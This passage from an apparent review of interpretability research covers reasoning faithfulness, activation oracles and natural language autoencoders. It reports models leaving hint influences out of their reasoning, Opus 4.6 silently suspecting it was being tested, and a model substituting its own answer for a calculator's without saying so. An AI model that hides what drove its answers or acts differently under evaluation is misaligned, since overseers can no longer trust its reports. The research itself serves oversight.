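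Hint tests measure one kind of omission. A model can fail to mention a hint's influence and still depend on written steps for a long calculation. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, but that comparison used only one type of hint on one benchmark.

Asking a model directly is not reliable either. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, showed two Qwen models their own answers to questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Each question included the user's opinion, and the model had agreed with it. They then asked the model whether its answer would change without the opinion. They knew the correct response because they had run each question with and without the opinion. The opinion had made a large difference in half of the 300 cases for each model. The table shows how often each respondent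 answered "yes".

| Respondent | Opinion had mattered | Opinion had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3-8B's transcripts | 67% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B after training | 11% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reading Qwen3.5-397B's transcripts | 32% | 3% |

Before training, the smaller model always output "yes" and the larger one always output "no", so their answers were uninformative. Training on tens of thousands of other prompt changes with known effects greatly improved the smaller model's answers, but the larger one still output "no" in most cases where there was an influence.

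### Translating activations into words

If a model's own text leaves something out, another model might read its activations and describe them. One argument for this approach is what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a language model interpreting itself can reach internal information that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. Developers usually start the explainer model as a copy of the model it will explain, which tends to work better than starting from a different one.

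Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained explainers to answer questions about activations. They insert an activation vector *v* from the target model into the explainer's residual stream *h*, in place of a word in the question:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

The formula gives the added vector the same length as the activation already there. The explainer was trained on about a million examples of three types: questions about instructions given to the target model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks that involved predicting the words just before or after the activations.

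The team then tested explainers on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group gave clues to a secret word but never stated it. The explainer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. The word was not in the text, and the explainer had never trained on activations from these models, so this is good evidence that it got information from the activations.

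Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without questions and answers. One copy of the target model turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and another copy, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training minimises

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Text provides no usable gradient, so the describing model learns by reinforcement learning and receives a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction. Both copies first learn from summaries Claude wrote, because some early runs without this step produced garbled text. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

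The two copies could develop a private code that only looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

This design could also let a deliberation module write to hidden states in words. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's residual stream. The poem ended with the new rhyme about half the time, though some completions were odd.

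The descriptions also suggest thoughts that the model did not write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was taking a test. On ten of 16 tests, they found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work. On seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned the suspicion. The rate generally fell when they made the tests more realistic, which supports the measurement, but nobody can observe the model's belief to confirm it.

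Individual claims in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. False claims about the input did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details. The method also takes a lot of compute, because describing one activation requires about 500 tokens.

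### Do explainers read the activations?

An explainer can answer correctly without learning anything about the target model's computation. If the target reads "Japan" and someone asks the explainer for the country's currency, the explainer may recover the word "Japan" from the activations and supply "yen" from its own knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a standard benchmark with six kinds of facts. An explainer trained from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, as did the ordinary model when given the original text and no activations. With Ministral, the ordinary model given only the text averaged 68%, while the explainer averaged 61%. High scores on this benchmark therefore do not show that an explainer uses anything beyond the input.

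They then trained target models on facts about invented people. When each person's details fitted common associations with the name, the explainer identified the country of origin 72% of the time. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details, and to zero when both the names and the details were made up. In a reverse test, the explainer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. The explainer still gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so 12% could be luck, but 45% suggests that the explainer's answers came from its own knowledge.

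The later activation oracles partly address this criticism, because they recovered secrets and biographical facts that existed only in the target model's weights. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that the oracles are still hard to evaluate, since they can often reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that text.

### Predicting behaviour from a transcript

A useful explanation should help someone predict what a model will do when the circumstances change. In one case, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues studied how Gemma-3-27B described a short function that returns random whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, the model gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 responses.

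They collected 1,294 such claims about whether a particular change to a prompt would alter Gemma's behaviour. Other language models estimated the probability that each claim was true, either from the transcript alone or with one of three tools for reading activations. The table shows their AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
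|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly worsened Gemini's. The natural language descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. Of 479 prompt changes that affected Gemma's behaviour, the descriptions explicitly identified only three as causes.

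Sometimes a description pointed to the wrong cause. Gemma once filled in "xqc" as the name of a video channel because an unrelated tool in the prompt used it as a default value. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The test favours transcripts because every cause was in the prompt. Explainers may be more useful when the cause is absent from the text, as with the secret words. The predictors also could not change the activations and observe the effect, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the rabbit rhyme.

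Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also tested privileged access more directly. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of the two models, then compared how well each predicted that model's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. An earlier study of the same two models had found an advantage in self-prediction on questions with hints, so the effect may depend on the task or the amount of training. Barez and colleagues report that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but predict the randomness setting of their own output no better than that of other models. Privileged access may exist for some tasks, but a deliberation module could not depend on it.

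### Which requirements does text meet?

A deliberation module needs variables it can read, stable meanings for them and a way to write its results back. Text provides readable variables. The phrase "a green square and a red circle" also shows which colour belongs to which shape, unlike the four-neuron code. But the module can read only what the model writes, and the hint experiments show that the text may omit something that changed the answer.

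The rules of a formal language also fix what its symbols mean. Lean's subtraction always works the same way, even when it is the wrong operation for a bank balance. The meanings of ordinary words depend more on context, and no checker ensures that a model uses "green" in the same sense throughout an argument.

Using text only partly solves the problem of getting a module's result back into the model. The module can add its result to the model's input, so nobody has to find the right direction in activation space, but the model may not use it. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' case studies, Opus 4.6 received a wrong answer from a calculator but output the correct answer it had already computed, with no mention of the substitution. If the calculator had been right and the model wrong, the same behaviour would have made the tool useless.
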